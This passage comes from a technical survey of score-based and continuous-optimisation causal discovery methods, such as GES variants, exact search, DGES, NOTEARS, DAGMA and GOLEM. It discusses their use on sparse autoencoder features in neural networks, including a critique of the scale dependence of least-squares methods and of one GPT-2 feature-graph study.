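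BIC does show whether the triangle needs all its edges. Removing A → C raises the residual variance of C from 1 to 1.2, so including the edge improves the fit by (n/2) ln 1.2, or 0.091 per row. The penalty for the edge is ½ ln n, which is smaller than the improvement from about 15 rows on. With 1,000 rows, the improvement is 91 and the penalty is 3.5.

Adding an edge raises the BIC score roughly when PC's test statistic for that edge would exceed √(ln n), which is 2.6 for 1,000 rows and 3.7 for a million. BIC therefore behaves like a test whose significance level becomes stricter with more data, from about 0.9 percent at 1,000 rows to about 0.02 percent at a million, while PC's usual threshold stays at 1.96, the 5 percent level.

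BIC's stricter threshold doesn't protect against dependent rows. In the earlier example, where a million tokens carried about as much information as 19,600 independent rows, around 60 percent of unrelated pairs would pass BIC's threshold, compared with 78 percent for PC. A reasonable correction is to multiply the log-likelihood by 19,600/1,000,000 and use n = 19,600 in the penalty.

The linear Gaussian form also has the same trouble with ReLU features as partial correlation, so BIC will favor an edge between two features that have only a common cause. For features coded as on or off, the usual score is BDeu, which is the log of the table's average probability over all possible parameter values under a uniform prior. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) note in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* that, for a fixed prior strength, the difference between BDeu and BIC stays bounded as the data grow.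 In such models the penalty depends on the number of parameters rather than the number of edges. A binary feature with five binary parents needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of their values, so the penalty grows quickly with the number of parents.

For continuous variables with nonlinear relations, Li and colleagues use a generalized score. They compute it by predicting each variable from its parents with kernel regression and measuring the fit on held-out rows. The score doesn't assume anything about the shape of the relations, but they ran it on simulated tables of at most 10 variables and 250 rows.

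### Greedy Equivalence Search

Greedy Equivalence Search (GES), which David Chickering published in 2002, searches over Markov equivalence classes rather than individual DAGs. Its forward phase starts with no edges. At each step, it considers every class it can reach by adding one arrow to any DAG in the current class, and moves to the one that raises the score most. It stops when no addition raises the score. The backward phase then does the same with deletions. An optional phase that reverses arrows often helps on finite data.

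With 1,000 rows of the noisy example, GES takes three forward steps:

| Graph | Product of residual variances | Score above the empty graph |
|---|---|---|
| No edges | 26.25 | 0 |
| A – B | 5.25 | 801 |
| A – B – C | 1.2 | 1,536 |
| Triangle | 1 | 1,623 |

The choice of DAG matters at the second step. The class A – B contains both A → B and B → A. Adding B → C to either one improves the fit by 738, but adding C → B to A → B makes B a collider and improves the fit by only 112. After the third step, deleting any edge would lower the score by at least 88, so the backward phase changes nothing and GES returns the same undirected triangle as PC.

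Chickering proved that, with unlimited data, GES finds the true equivalence class if the score is locally consistent and the Markov condition, causal faithfulness and causal sufficiency hold. A score is locally consistent if, with enough rows, adding X → Y raises it when X and Y are dependent given Y's current parents, and lowers it when they are independent. BIC has this property for linear Gaussian models. Local consistency ensures that some insertion raises the score whenever the current graph implies an independence that does not hold in the data, so the forward phase cannot stop until the graph implies no false independence. The resulting graph may have too many edges, and the backward phase removes the surplus. PC also assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and sufficiency, so an SAE feature missing from the table can produce a false edge with either algorithm.

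On finite data, GES can fail to find the best-scoring graph. Nazaret and Blei simulated linear Gaussian data with 10 to 100 variables and found that the true graph consistently scored higher on BIC than the graph GES returned. GES also returned too many edges, especially when the true graph was dense. Their explanation is that the forward phase inserts so many wrong edges that no single deletion improves the score, though a combination of changes would.

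More data did not reliably make GES more accurate. With 50 variables averaging three parents each, its accuracy fell beyond 10,000 rows. With 15 variables, it fell around 10,000 rows and began to recover only after 100,000. A guarantee about infinite data is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a table with a million rows of features. Raising α to 10 reduced the errors, but larger values increased them again.

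### Faster and more careful searches

Joseph Ramsey and colleagues published fast GES (FGES) in 2017 in *A million variables and more*. One insertion changes only a few edges of the CPDAG, so FGES can reuse most of the candidate moves and their scores in the next step. Nazaret and Blei found FGES slightly less accurate than plain GES in their simulations, because one of its shortcuts discards some valid insertions.

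XGES changes the order in which GES makes its moves. Its core, XGES-0, makes the best deletion whenever one would raise the score, instead of waiting for a backward phase. If no deletion helps, it looks for reversals, and it inserts an edge only if no reversal helps either. The full XGES then tries to escape the local optimum where XGES-0 stopped. It forces the deletion of one edge, forbids reinserting it, and runs XGES-0 again from there. If the final score is better, it keeps the new graph and starts over; otherwise it restores the edge and tries the next one.

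XGES-0 and XGES both keep the guarantee of GES. In simulations with 25 and 50 variables and 10,000 rows, XGES recovered the true class more accurately than GES at every density tested with two or more parents per variable. With one parent per variable, the methods did about equally well. XGES-0 was up to 30 times faster than GES, and XGES up to 10 times faster. Part of the speedup comes from more efficient bookkeeping of the candidate moves, so a simple implementation of the same idea would not gain that part.

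*Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2025) tries to prevent the wrong insertions. It proves that GES finds the true class in the limit even if it takes any insertion that raises the score, not just the best one, so the search can choose among them more carefully. In one of the paper's examples, variables X₁ and Y are independent given Z, so the true graph has no edge between them. But in a member of the current class where Z is not a parent of Y, adding X₁ → Y raises the score. In 31 of 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 rows each, this wrong insertion scored highest of the three candidates compared.

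Their remedy uses evidence that GES ignores. If adding X → Y to some DAG in the class lowers the score, then X and Y are probably independent given Y's parents in that DAG, so no edge should join them. ConservativeInsert drops a pair as soon as any insertion for it lowers the score. SafeInsert checks each pair in only one DAG from the class and drops the pair if adding the edge lowers that DAG's score.

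With either rule, LGES was more accurate than GES and up to ten times faster on simulated data. ConservativeInsert improved accuracy the most, halving the structural Hamming distance to about 30 wrong edges in graphs with 150 variables and about 300 true edges. Only SafeInsert has a proof that it reaches the true class in the limit. Whether ConservativeInsert also does is an open question, so users have to choose between its better simulation results and SafeInsert's proof.

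LGES can also start from a draft graph, which could help someone who has a rough circuit from another method. It uses the draft only to decide which insertions to try first, and it adds an edge only if the score rises. GES started from the same draft would have to delete each false edge later, and often fails to. In tests with up to 50 variables and 1,000 rows, LGES with ConservativeInsert did no worse than GES without a draft, even when half or more of the edges in LGES's draft were false.

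All of these results come from linear Gaussian data with independent rows, and feature tables are neither linear Gaussian nor independent. The problem of size also remains, since Ejaz and Bareinboim went up to 500 variables and a full SAE dictionary has tens of thousands. (LGES can also use data from interventions, a matter for the discussion of experiments on the network.)

### Searching over orderings

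Finding the best graph is much easier once the order of the variables is fixed. A method can then select each variable's best-scoring set of parents from the variables before it, without creating a loop or affecting the other selections. Permutation-based methods therefore search over orderings and keep the one that gives the sparsest graph. For a chain X → Z → Y, the order X, Z, Y gives a graph with two edges, but X, Y, Z gives three, because X and Y are dependent unless Z is known.

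GRaSP, by Wai-Yin Lam, Bryan Andrews and Joseph Ramsey, rearranges the order of the variables step by step towards sparser graphs. BOSS (best order score search) takes one variable at a time, tries it in every position and leaves it where the total score is highest. Both avoid some of the local optima where GES gets stuck, because moving one variable can change several edges at once. In Li and colleagues' tests on simulated data with up to 16 variables, some of them deterministic, GRaSP did slightly better than GES but took somewhat longer.

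Much of this search is unnecessary for a model graph, because the layers already supply most of the order.

### Exact search and the sparsest graph

Exact search finds the graph with the highest score, so it can't get stuck in a local optimum. Dynamic programming does this without listing every DAG, by finding the best graph for each subset of the variables, starting with single variables. Some variable must come last in the order of the best graph on {A, B, C}, so that graph consists of the best graph on the other two variables plus the best parents for the last one. The A* algorithm treats this as a shortest-path problem from the empty set to the full set, and can skip subsets that cannot lie on the shortest path. There are still about a million subsets for 20 variables and a billion for 30, so exact search is only practical for small tables or small parts of large ones.

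Exact search avoids local optima and relies on a weaker assumption than faithfulness. Under this assumption, called sparsest Markov representation (SMR), the true equivalence class has fewer edges than any other class that implies no false independence. Li and colleagues report a proof by Ignavier Ng and colleagues (2021) that, for linear models, exact search with BIC finds the true class in the large-sample limit if and only if SMR holds. They extend this result to nonlinear models with the generalized score, under some further conditions. SMR holds whenever faithfulness does, and can also hold in some cases where faithfulness fails.

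For instance, suppose P and Q are independent features with variance 1, R is exactly P + Q, and T is R plus independent noise. The true graph has three arrows, P → R, Q → R and R → T. PC removes P – T and Q – T, then also removes R → T because P and Q together determine R. This leaves T disconnected. A score-based search must still account for T's dependence on the other features. One arrow from R fits as well as two from P and Q, so the penalty selects the single arrow. No other class fits as well with only three edges, so SMR holds and exact search finds the true graph.

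The assumption fails in the example where C = −A + 0.5B + V. The effects of A on C cancel, and the graph A → B ← C has residual variances 1, 0.8 and 1.25, whose product is 1. This graph therefore fits as well as the true graph and has one edge fewer, so exact search would return the same wrong collider as PC.

### GES for deterministic relations

Since exact search tolerates some deterministic relations but is too slow for large tables, Li and colleagues use it only where it is needed. Their method, determinism-aware GES (DGES), first looks for minimal deterministic clusters, which are the smallest groups of variables in which one member is a function of the rest. In the example above, {P, Q, R} is such a cluster. DGES then works in three phases:

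1. It marks the deterministic variables by predicting each one from the rest, then searches them for minimal clusters by trying sets of increasing size.
2. It runs a modified GES on the whole table. When the current parents determine one of the two variables under comparison, their apparent independence means nothing, so DGES treats the pair as dependent and keeps the edge. The resulting graph implies no false independence but has surplus edges.
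3. It runs exact search on the clusters and their neighbours, which removes the surplus where SMR allows.

In the first phase, searching 20 deterministic variables for clusters takes up to about 10 million checks, and searching 30 takes up to 16 billion. A table with all the features of one layer and enough of the layer below to determine them would contain far more than 30 deterministic variables.

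The DGES guarantee covers the whole graph except the edges inside a cluster, so it includes the edges that link a cluster to other variables. It holds only if each outside variable has at least two fewer parents in a cluster than the cluster has variables. An outside feature may therefore have one parent in a cluster of three, like {P, Q, R}, but none in a cluster of two. Two duplicate features form a cluster of two, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any feature that one of them influences.

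Li and colleagues tested DGES on linear data with 8 to 16 variables and nonlinear data with 6 to 10, using ten random datasets per setting. They measured accuracy only on the edges between clusters and other variables. DGES and A* were generally the most accurate, followed by GES and then a version of PC adapted to determinism. The running time of A* rose steeply with the number of variables, while that of DGES rose much less. These results are good evidence that DGES helps with one or two small clusters, but there is no evidence yet that it helps with tables of hundreds of features.

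They also applied DGES to clinical drug data with 32 variables and 4,194 rows. It found three correct clusters, one of which contained height, weight and body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height. Inside that cluster, it drew weight → BMI and weight → height but missed the height → BMI arrow that the formula requires.

Their smallest example is the most informative for neural features. In US census data for 2021, one column holds annual income and another holds the same income multiplied by a constant. PC connected the two columns to each other and to nothing else. DGES linked income to occupation, and the rescaled copy to sex and age. That improves on PC, since income should be connected to something other than its copy. But the two columns carry identical information, so the data cannot determine which one to link to occupation and which to sex and age. Merging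 the columns first would have avoided this arbitrary choice.

### The noiseless example

In the noiseless version of the three features, B is exactly 2A, so its residual variance given A is zero. Because BIC takes the logarithm of that variance, the log-likelihood becomes infinite for every graph that joins A and B. To keep the score finite, Li and colleagues add a small constant ξ to each residual variance before taking the logarithm.

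The drawback of using ξ is that DAGs in the same equivalence class can now score differently. A → B leaves variances of 1 and ξ, while B → A leaves 4 and ξ, so with 1,000 rows A → B scores 693 points higher only because A has the smaller variance. Changing the units would change this difference. In larger clusters, this can affect which edges an exact search returns inside the cluster, which is another reason not to interpret those edges.

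The constant also can't save the third edge. C is A + 0.5B + V, which equals 2A + V and also equals B + V. These two-edge graphs therefore fit exactly as well as the true graph:

| Graph | Residual variance of C | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| A → B, A → C and B → C (true) | 1 | 3 |
| A → B and A → C | 1 | 2 |
| A → B and B → C | 1 | 2 |

SMR fails because some graphs sparser than the true one imply no false independence. Exact search returns one of these two-edge graphs, and the choice is arbitrary because their scores tie. DGES has the same problem. Its second phase keeps all three edges because A determines B, so the modified rule ignores the apparent independence of B and C. Its third phase then removes either A – C or B – C as unnecessary.

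Still, losing one edge is better than PC's result, which cut C off completely. The same contrast holds for nearly exact relations, which are likely more common in practice. If B's own noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, BIC needs about 3,250 rows to keep all three edges, roughly twice as many as PC's test. With too few rows, BIC drops only one of C's two edges, because dropping both would ruin the fit, while PC tests each edge separately and deletes both. A score-based method is therefore the better choice for learning a graph from highly redundant features without experiments, though an edge into one of a group of near-duplicates should be read as an edge into the group.

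Software may not follow the published method. According to its documentation, the DGES implementation in the Python library causal-learn skips the exact search by default because it takes too much computation, so extra edges may remain in the graph. The program flags a deterministic relation when the ratio of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues falls below 0.000001. For A and a B with noise of 0.1, the ratio is about 0.0004, so the program would treat them as ordinary variables.

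### Graphs over concepts

Two recent studies used GES on variables with a human meaning inside a larger model. Both learned data graphs.

De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use GES to learn a causal graph over the concepts in a concept bottleneck model. This kind of network first predicts named concepts, such as "smoker" or "bronchitis", and then computes its answer from them. Ordinarily every concept feeds directly into the answer, but De Felice and colleagues make the network compute each concept from its parents in the graph. They run GES on a table of concept labels, which come from annotations or from an image-and-text model. GES leaves some edges undirected, so they ask a language model with access to relevant documents to direct or discard each one, and take the most frequent of ten answers.

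This last step makes sense only for a data graph. A language model may well correctly state that smoking causes bronchitis, but that is no evidence about the order in which another network computes its features. De Felice and colleagues built their network to compute along the arrows of the data graph, so that graph is also the model graph. Somebody studying an existing network has to discover the model graph.

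De Felice and colleagues tested the pipeline on image datasets and on five standard simulated networks with 8 to 56 variables, drawing 10,000 rows from each network. On the smallest, a lung-disease network called Asia, the learned graph was nearly correct, missing only the edge from a visit to Asia to tuberculosis. On a car-insurance network, the model predicted its target with 66.4 percent accuracy whether it used the true graph or the learned one. They take such results as a sign of the learned graph's quality, but the evidence is weak. They also prove that their model can approximate any function whatever graph it is given, so a wrong graph could predict just as well.

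They chose GES because it did well against other discovery algorithms. One of the two measures in that comparison was a structural Hamming distance with unequal weights, and the weights matter for how much the ranking means:

| Error in the learned graph | Penalty |
|---|---|
| False arrow | 1 |
| False undirected edge | 1/2 |
| Reversed arrow | 1/3 |
| Missing edge | 1/4 |
| True arrow left undirected | 1/5 |

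They reason that a false edge harms their model more than a missing one. The Asia network has eight edges, and with these weights an empty graph would get a distance of 2, the same as a graph with all eight edges and two false arrows. The measure therefore favors cautious methods, and a researcher who cares more about missed edges could rank the algorithms differently. Their other measure counts incorrect edges without these weights.

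Measurements are imperfect detectors of what they measure. Annotated labels hide this problem, which Zhang, Wang and Gu address. Their method assumes that a few hidden yes-or-no variables, such as whether a student has mastered a skill, influence each other through a DAG and also influence the observed data, such as test answers. It first estimates how the observations depend on the hidden variables and how probable each combination of hidden values is. It then draws a new table of hidden values from the estimated probabilities and runs GES with the BDeu score on that table.

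Running GES directly on the output of imperfect detectors can add false edges, as with the storm feature that misses a third of storms. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by modelling the detection errors, estimating the distribution of the hidden variables, and running GES on a new table sampled from that estimate. The estimated probabilities are slightly wrong, and if the new table were large enough, GES would add edges to fit those errors. The proof of consistency therefore requires the table's number of rows to grow more slowly than N ln N, where N is the number of original rows. In their main experiments, the new table has N rows.

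In simulations with five hidden variables and three different graphs, the new method's average structural Hamming distance was between 0.4 and 1.4 with 1,000 rows and zero with 10,000. An earlier method by Kivva and colleagues had a distance of about 22 throughout. The comparison favours the new method because it was given the number of hidden variables and the form of the measurements, which the earlier method was designed to work without. The simulated data also satisfied the conditions of the identifiability theorem.

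In principle, this approach could treat SAE features as noisy measurements of whatever the text is about. Size is again the obstacle, because the method estimates a probability for every combination of the hidden variables' values. That means 32 probabilities for five binary variables and about a million for twenty.

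## Continuous optimisation over graphs

GES and its relatives move from one graph to the next by changing an edge or an ordering. NOTEARS, introduced in *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018), puts all the edge weights into one matrix and adjusts them together with standard numerical optimisation. It takes about 50 lines of Python, and later versions run on graphics processors and handle thousands of variables, which makes the method attractive for SAE features. It also directs every edge, whereas PC and GES leave some undirected, but the extra directions depend on the scale of the variables, which for SAE features is partly a convention.

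### Counting closed walks

Let W be a d × d matrix, where Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from variable i to variable j, or zero if there is no arrow. To use gradients, we need a smooth function of W that equals zero exactly when the graph has no loops.

Suppose first that the matrix B contains only zeros and ones. Entry (i, j) of B² is the sum of BᵢₘBₘⱼ over every m, so it counts the two-step walks from i to j. Likewise, the entries of Bᵏ count walks of k steps, and its diagonal entries count closed walks, which end where they began. The trace tr(Bᵏ), the sum of these diagonal entries, is zero for every k ≥ 1 exactly when the graph is a DAG.

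Real weights can be negative, so the contributions of two loops could cancel. NOTEARS avoids this by squaring every entry of W, which gives the matrix W∘W. The sum over all walk lengths could also be infinite, so NOTEARS divides the term for k steps by k!, which makes the sum finite for any matrix. The result is the power series of the matrix exponential:

tr(exp(W∘W)) = d + tr(W∘W) + tr((W∘W)²)/2! + tr((W∘W)³)/3! + …

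The d at the start comes from walks of zero steps, one per variable. Subtracting it gives the constraint function

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d

which is never negative and equals zero if and only if W is a DAG.

For example, adding an arrow C → A with weight w to the noisy three-feature model creates two loops. The squared weights multiply to 1 × w² = w² around A → C → A, and to 4 × 0.25 × w² = w² around A → B → C → A. A loop of k steps has k possible starting points, so it contributes k/k! times the product of its squared weights. The two loops together give about w² + w²/2, so h is about 0.015 when w = 0.1.

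The gradient of h with respect to Wᵢⱼ is 2Wᵢⱼ times entry (j, i) of exp(W∘W). It is non-zero only if there is an arrow from i to j and a walk back from j to i. The constraint therefore shrinks only the weights of arrows that are part of a loop.

### The NOTEARS algorithm

With X as the table of n rows and d centred columns, NOTEARS solves

minimise (1/2n)‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁ subject to h(W) = 0

The first term is half the sum of the residual variances when W predicts each column from its parents. The second is an L1 penalty, λ times the summed absolute weights, which pushes weak edges towards zero. Zheng and colleagues turn this constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones by the augmented Lagrangian method, which minimises

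(1/2n)‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁ + (ρ/2)h(W)² + αh(W)

The loop works as follows:

1. Minimise this function over W, raising ρ until h falls below a set fraction of its previous value.
2. Increase α by ρh(W), so that any remaining loops cost more in the next round.
3. Repeat until h is below a tolerance such as 10⁻⁸, which usually takes fewer than ten rounds.
4. Set every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold ω to zero.

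The threshold is needed because the optimiser leaves many small weights and h never reaches exactly zero. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ on h still allows two opposite arrows of weight 0.01 between the same pair of variables.

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023) point out in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* that most studies use a threshold of 0.3 on simulated graphs whose true weights lie between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, which amounts to knowing in advance how strong the edges are. When they simulated weaker edges with a million rows, a threshold of 0.3 removed true edges and made every method they tested less accurate. Whether an edge passes the threshold also depends on the units of the variables. In the example, the weight of B → C is 0.5, but if we record C in units ten times as large, the weight becomes 0.05 and NOTEARS deletes the edge.

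Each evaluation of h and its gradient takes time proportional to d³, which is about 260,000 for 64 features and 3.5 × 10¹³ for a dictionary of 32,768 features. At the larger size, W alone has more than a billion entries, so using a full dictionary is still impractical.

The objective is also not convex, so the optimiser can stop at a local minimum. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with 10 variables, it usually got close to the global minimum. On simulated graphs of up to 100 variables, NOTEARS was more accurate than fast GES, especially on dense graphs. Its advantage disappeared on real measurements of 11 proteins and phospholipids in human cells, where the network accepted by biologists has 20 edges. The graphs from both methods had a structural Hamming distance of 22 from that network, while an empty graph would have had a distance of 20.

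### DAGMA's log-determinant

Dividing by k! makes long loops nearly invisible. A loop of 13 arrows with weight 1 adds only 1/12!, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, to h, which is below the usual tolerance. Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, replaced the matrix exponential with a log-determinant:

h(W) = −ln det(sI − W∘W) + d ln s

Here I is the identity matrix and s is a positive number, usually close to 1. The formula applies only where the largest absolute eigenvalue of W∘W is below s. Every DAG satisfies this condition because the eigenvalues of its W∘W are all zero. Within that region, h is zero if and only if W represents a DAG.

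With s = 1, the function equals the sum over k of tr((W∘W)ᵏ)/k, whereas NOTEARS divides by k!. The trace counts a loop of length k once for each of its k starting points, so dividing by k gives every loop its full weight, regardless of length. In the example with the added arrow C → A, both loops now contribute w², and h is −ln(1 − 2w²), or about 0.020 for w = 0.1.

Bello and colleagues claim that DAGMA detects long loops, that its gradients are at least as large as those of NOTEARS and so fade less as W approaches a DAG, and that its constraint takes about a tenth of the time to compute. The time still grows as d³. They also drop the augmented Lagrangian. DAGMA starts from W = 0 and minimises μ × (fit + L1 penalty) + h(W), then reduces μ, typically by a factor of ten, and continues from the previous solution. As μ approaches zero, the result is guaranteed to be a DAG.

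In simulations with 20 to 1,000 variables and four edges per variable, DAGMA was faster and more accurate than NOTEARS. Both methods fitted linear models by least squares, so DAGMA was better at optimising the same objective. Bello and colleagues note that DAGMA assumes causal sufficiency and that edges in the learned graph are not guaranteed to be causal.

### GOLEM and nonlinear versions

Without a strict constraint, least squares produces loops. Each column's error depends only on its own incoming weights, so the best unconstrained solution regresses every variable on all the others, and two correlated variables get arrows in both directions. Ng, Ghassami and Zhang (2020), in *On the Role of Sparsity and DAG Constraints for Learning Linear DAGs*, therefore replaced least squares with the Gaussian likelihood. Their method, GOLEM, has two versions of the fit term:

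GOLEM-EV (equal noise variances): (d/2) ln ‖X − XW‖² − ln |det(I − W)|

GOLEM-NV (unequal noise variances): ½ Σ ln ‖xⱼ − XWⱼ‖² − ln |det(I − W)|

In the second formula, xⱼ is column j of the table and Wⱼ holds the weights into it. The determinant is 1 for any DAG, so its logarithm is zero. For graphs with cycles, this term removes the advantage that least squares gives them. GOLEM can therefore treat acyclicity as a soft penalty, adding fixed multiples of h(W) and ‖W‖₁ instead of using the augmented Lagrangian. On a GPU, GOLEM-EV fitted graphs of 3,200 variables in 12.4 hours.

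For a DAG, GOLEM-NV's fit term is the same as BIC's, so it cannot direct the edges of the triangle either. GOLEM-EV ranks DAGs as least squares does, so it depends on scale in the same way.

The nonlinear versions replace each weighted sum with a function fⱼ, such as a small neural network in the case of NOTEARS-MLP. Entry (i, j) of the matrix becomes the overall size of the derivative of fⱼ with respect to variable i, which is zero exactly when fⱼ ignores that variable. The constraint h then applies to this matrix unchanged. Such a version could fit the bent responses of ReLU features, where a linear model leaves false dependences behind, but it has many more parameters to estimate. (Differentiable methods also exist for data from interventions, which belong with the experiments on the network.)

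### Directions that come from scale

BIC depends on the product of the residual variances, which is the same for all six orderings of the noisy example, whereas least squares depends on their sum. For a fixed product, the sum is smallest when the terms are equal. So if every variable has the same noise variance, the true order has the smallest sum.

The noisy example meets this condition because A, U and V all have variance 1. The table gives the sum of residual variances for each possible order of the variables, first on the original scale, then with every column divided by its standard deviation, and then with A multiplied by 10 and C divided by 10.

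| Order | Original | Standardised | A × 10, C ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (true) | 3.00 | 1.390 | 101.0 |
| A, C, B | 3.05 | 1.398 | 100.8 |
| B, A, C | 6.20 | 1.390 | 25.0 |
| B, C, A | 6.37 | 1.395 | 21.7 |
| C, A, B | 6.29 | 1.398 | 24.7 |
| C, B, A | 6.56 | 1.395 | 17.9 |

The three scales differ only in their units, and the causal relations are the same in each. On the original scale, least squares finds the true order. After standardising, all six orders score within 0.6 percent of each other, and the true order ties exactly with B, A, C, so even unlimited data could not determine the direction of the edge between A and B. On the third scale, the reverse order fits best and the true order fits worst.

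With two variables, the sum of residual variances for X → Y is Var(X) + Var(Y) − r²Var(Y), where r is their correlation. Least squares therefore picks the variable with the larger variance as the effect, whatever the true causal direction.

When the equal-noise assumption holds, least squares can recover the true graph in some cases where PC fails. In the cancelling example, C = −A + 0.5B + V, both PC and exact search with BIC return the wrong collider A → B ← C. The residual variances sum to 3 for the true graph and 3.05 for the collider, so least squares selects the true graph. But the difference is small and the true graph has larger weights, so an L1 penalty of λ = 0.03 is enough to make NOTEARS select the collider.

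Least squares can still be computed when relations are deterministic, because it doesn't take the logarithm of a zero variance, but its result depends even more on scale. In the noiseless example, A and B predict C equally well, and the L1 penalty selects B alone because B's weight would be 1 and A's would be 2. The true arrow A → C is therefore lost. If we divided B by 10, the penalty would select A.

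### The dispute over benchmarks

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, asked whether this dependence on scale explained the success of NOTEARS and GOLEM on simulated data. They defined varsortability as the share of directed paths in the true graph that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, counting ties as half. In the noisy example, varsortability is 1 on the original scale, ½ after standardising and 0 on the third scale.

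Simulated data usually have high varsortability because each variable inherits variance from its ancestors and adds its own noise. In the linear benchmarks that Reisach and colleagues examined, average varsortability was above 0.94. They built a deliberately naive method, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched the continuous methods on these benchmarks. Once the data were standardised, NOTEARS and GOLEM recovered neither the true DAG nor its equivalence class.

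Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, independently found the same weakness. On 1,000 rows from a four-variable linear model, NOTEARS came close to the truth on the original scale but reversed an edge after standardising, even with no L1 penalty. DirectLiNGAM, which uses the non-Gaussian shape of the noise, found the right graph on both scales. When Kaiser and Sipos repeatedly doubled the scale of one variable, its arrows changed from outgoing to incoming. Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, report that they could control the learned graph by changing variances, even when they could change only some of them.

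The main defence comes from Ng, Huang and Zhang, who dispute the explanation. They show that high varsortability is not enough for success, using a model of three variables whose variances rise along the true order. The edges P → Q, P → R and Q → R have weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the noise variances of P, Q and R are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The residual variances sum to 2 for the true graph, but to only 1.92 when Q → R is reversed. In 100 simulations with a million rows each, NOTEARS, GOLEM-EV and exhaustive search all returned the wrong graph.

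One possible explanation for why these methods fail on standardised data is that standardising makes the noise variances unequal. The guarantee behind least squares applies only when the noise ratio, the largest noise variance divided by the smallest, is close to 1. Standardising divides each noise variance by a different number. This raises the ratio from 1 to 5.25 in the noisy example, and in simulated graphs with 50 variables and many edges it reached about 2,000. On this account, the standardised data no longer satisfy the methods' assumptions, and discrete searches that use least squares fail too.

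This explanation is better, but it doesn't make the methods safer to use, because a researcher who doesn't know the natural scale of the variables doesn't know the noise ratio either.

GOLEM-NV allows unequal noise variances and its fit does not depend on units, but it did poorly when Ng and colleagues tested it on a million rows from sparse graphs with 50 variables and about 50 edges. Its structural Hamming distance, measured between CPDAGs, was 120, compared with 1.6 for PC and 0.6 for fast GES. An empty graph would have had a distance of 50. Local minima are the likely cause, because GOLEM-NV did well when it started from the fast GES solution. However, there is little reason to run it when fast GES already gives a good answer. Other search strategies, including DAGMA's, also did worse than an empty graph when they used the unequal-noise objective.

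The problem remains with nonlinear models. Kaiser and Sipos say that it affects NOTEARS-MLP, and Reisach and colleagues found average varsortability above 0.71 in common nonlinear benchmarks. When Ng and colleagues gave NOTEARS-MLP the unequal-noise objective, the distance between its estimated graphs and the true graphs, which had 15 variables and about 15 edges, remained at 10 even with 100,000 rows.

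### The scale of an SAE feature

SAE features have no natural scale. Multiplying a feature's activation by 10 and dividing its decoder column by 10 leaves the reconstructed activation vector unchanged. Many SAEs fix every decoder column at length 1, which sets the scale but does not make the noise variances equal.

Even with that convention, variance depends heavily on how often a feature fires. A feature that is on for 1 percent of tokens, always with activation 1, has a variance of 0.0099. At 20 percent, its variance would be 0.16. Other things being equal, least squares will therefore draw arrows from rare features to common ones. In a graph of several layers, activation vectors often grow longer with depth, which can give later features larger variances. NOTEARS might then draw most arrows from early layers to late ones, which a reader could take as evidence that the method had discovered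 the order of computation.

One way to check whether edge directions depend on the scale of the features is to fit the graph on the raw activations, on standardised ones, and on several copies with randomly rescaled columns, adjusting the penalty and threshold so that the graphs have similar numbers of edges. Directions that change between fits should not count as findings. Stable directions can still be wrong, because hidden common causes affect every fit. For a model graph, a simpler remedy is to fix at zero every weight from a later layer to an earlier one or between features of the same layer. The graph then cannot contain a loop, so h(W) is zero from the start and the problem reduces to regression with a known order.

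### Causal Concept Graphs

The graphs that Meherab and colleagues learned from GPT-2 Medium are the most direct application of these methods to SAE features. They describe their method, Causal Concept Graphs, as DAGMA-style, and fit each 64-feature graph by minimising

‖C − CW‖² + 0.02‖W‖₁ + 0.05 h(W)

where C is the table of feature activations. The h in this formula is the matrix exponential of NOTEARS, and their appendix confirms that they chose it over the log-determinant. They also keep its weight fixed at 0.05, without the augmented Lagrangian of NOTEARS or the shrinking μ of DAGMA. This combines least squares with a soft penalty, the pairing that GOLEM's authors warned against.

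Meherab and colleagues call the fitted graphs' h values effectively zero, but they range from 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁴, about 50,000 times the NOTEARS tolerance. For two opposite arrows with small weights a and b, h is about a²b², so the smallest reported value allows a two-way pair with weights of 0.15. It would also allow all 226 arrows of the smallest graph to form two-way pairs with weights of about 0.046. Both weights exceed the 0.01 threshold above which the evaluation counts an arrow, so the reported values do not establish that the graphs are acyclic.

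The paper describes no standardisation and no test on rescaled features, so the edge directions may reflect how often and how strongly each feature fires. The table also omits 192 of the SAE's 256 features, so many common causes are missing. The SAE compresses a 1,024-entry activation vector into those 256 features, whereas SAEs usually have more features than the vector has entries.

Their main evidence comes from a new measure, the Causal Fidelity Score, which compares 20 features selected by a method with 20 random ones. For each pair, it divides the selected feature's effect by the random feature's effect, raising any denominator below 0.001 to that value and capping the ratio at 10. The score is the average of these ratios.

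| How the features were selected | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing arrows in the learned graph | 5.65 |
| Largest variance ("ROME-style") | 3.38 |
| Largest activation | 2.48 |
| At random | 1.03 |

The comparison is circular because the "effects" come from the fitted matrix W, not from GPT-2. The graph method selects features by their outgoing arrows, and the score then measures effects along outgoing arrows. A random feature with no outgoing arrows has an effect of zero, so any selected feature compared with it gets the maximum ratio of 10 if its own effect is at least 0.01. If 52 percent of the random features had no outgoing arrows and every other pair tied, the score would be 5.65.

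Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap for this reason, and conclude that 5.65 is a lower bound on the true advantage. But capping a ratio is conservative only if the denominator is meaningful, and here it is zero because of how the score defines an effect. They suggest a better version, which would draw the random features only from those with at least one outgoing arrow.

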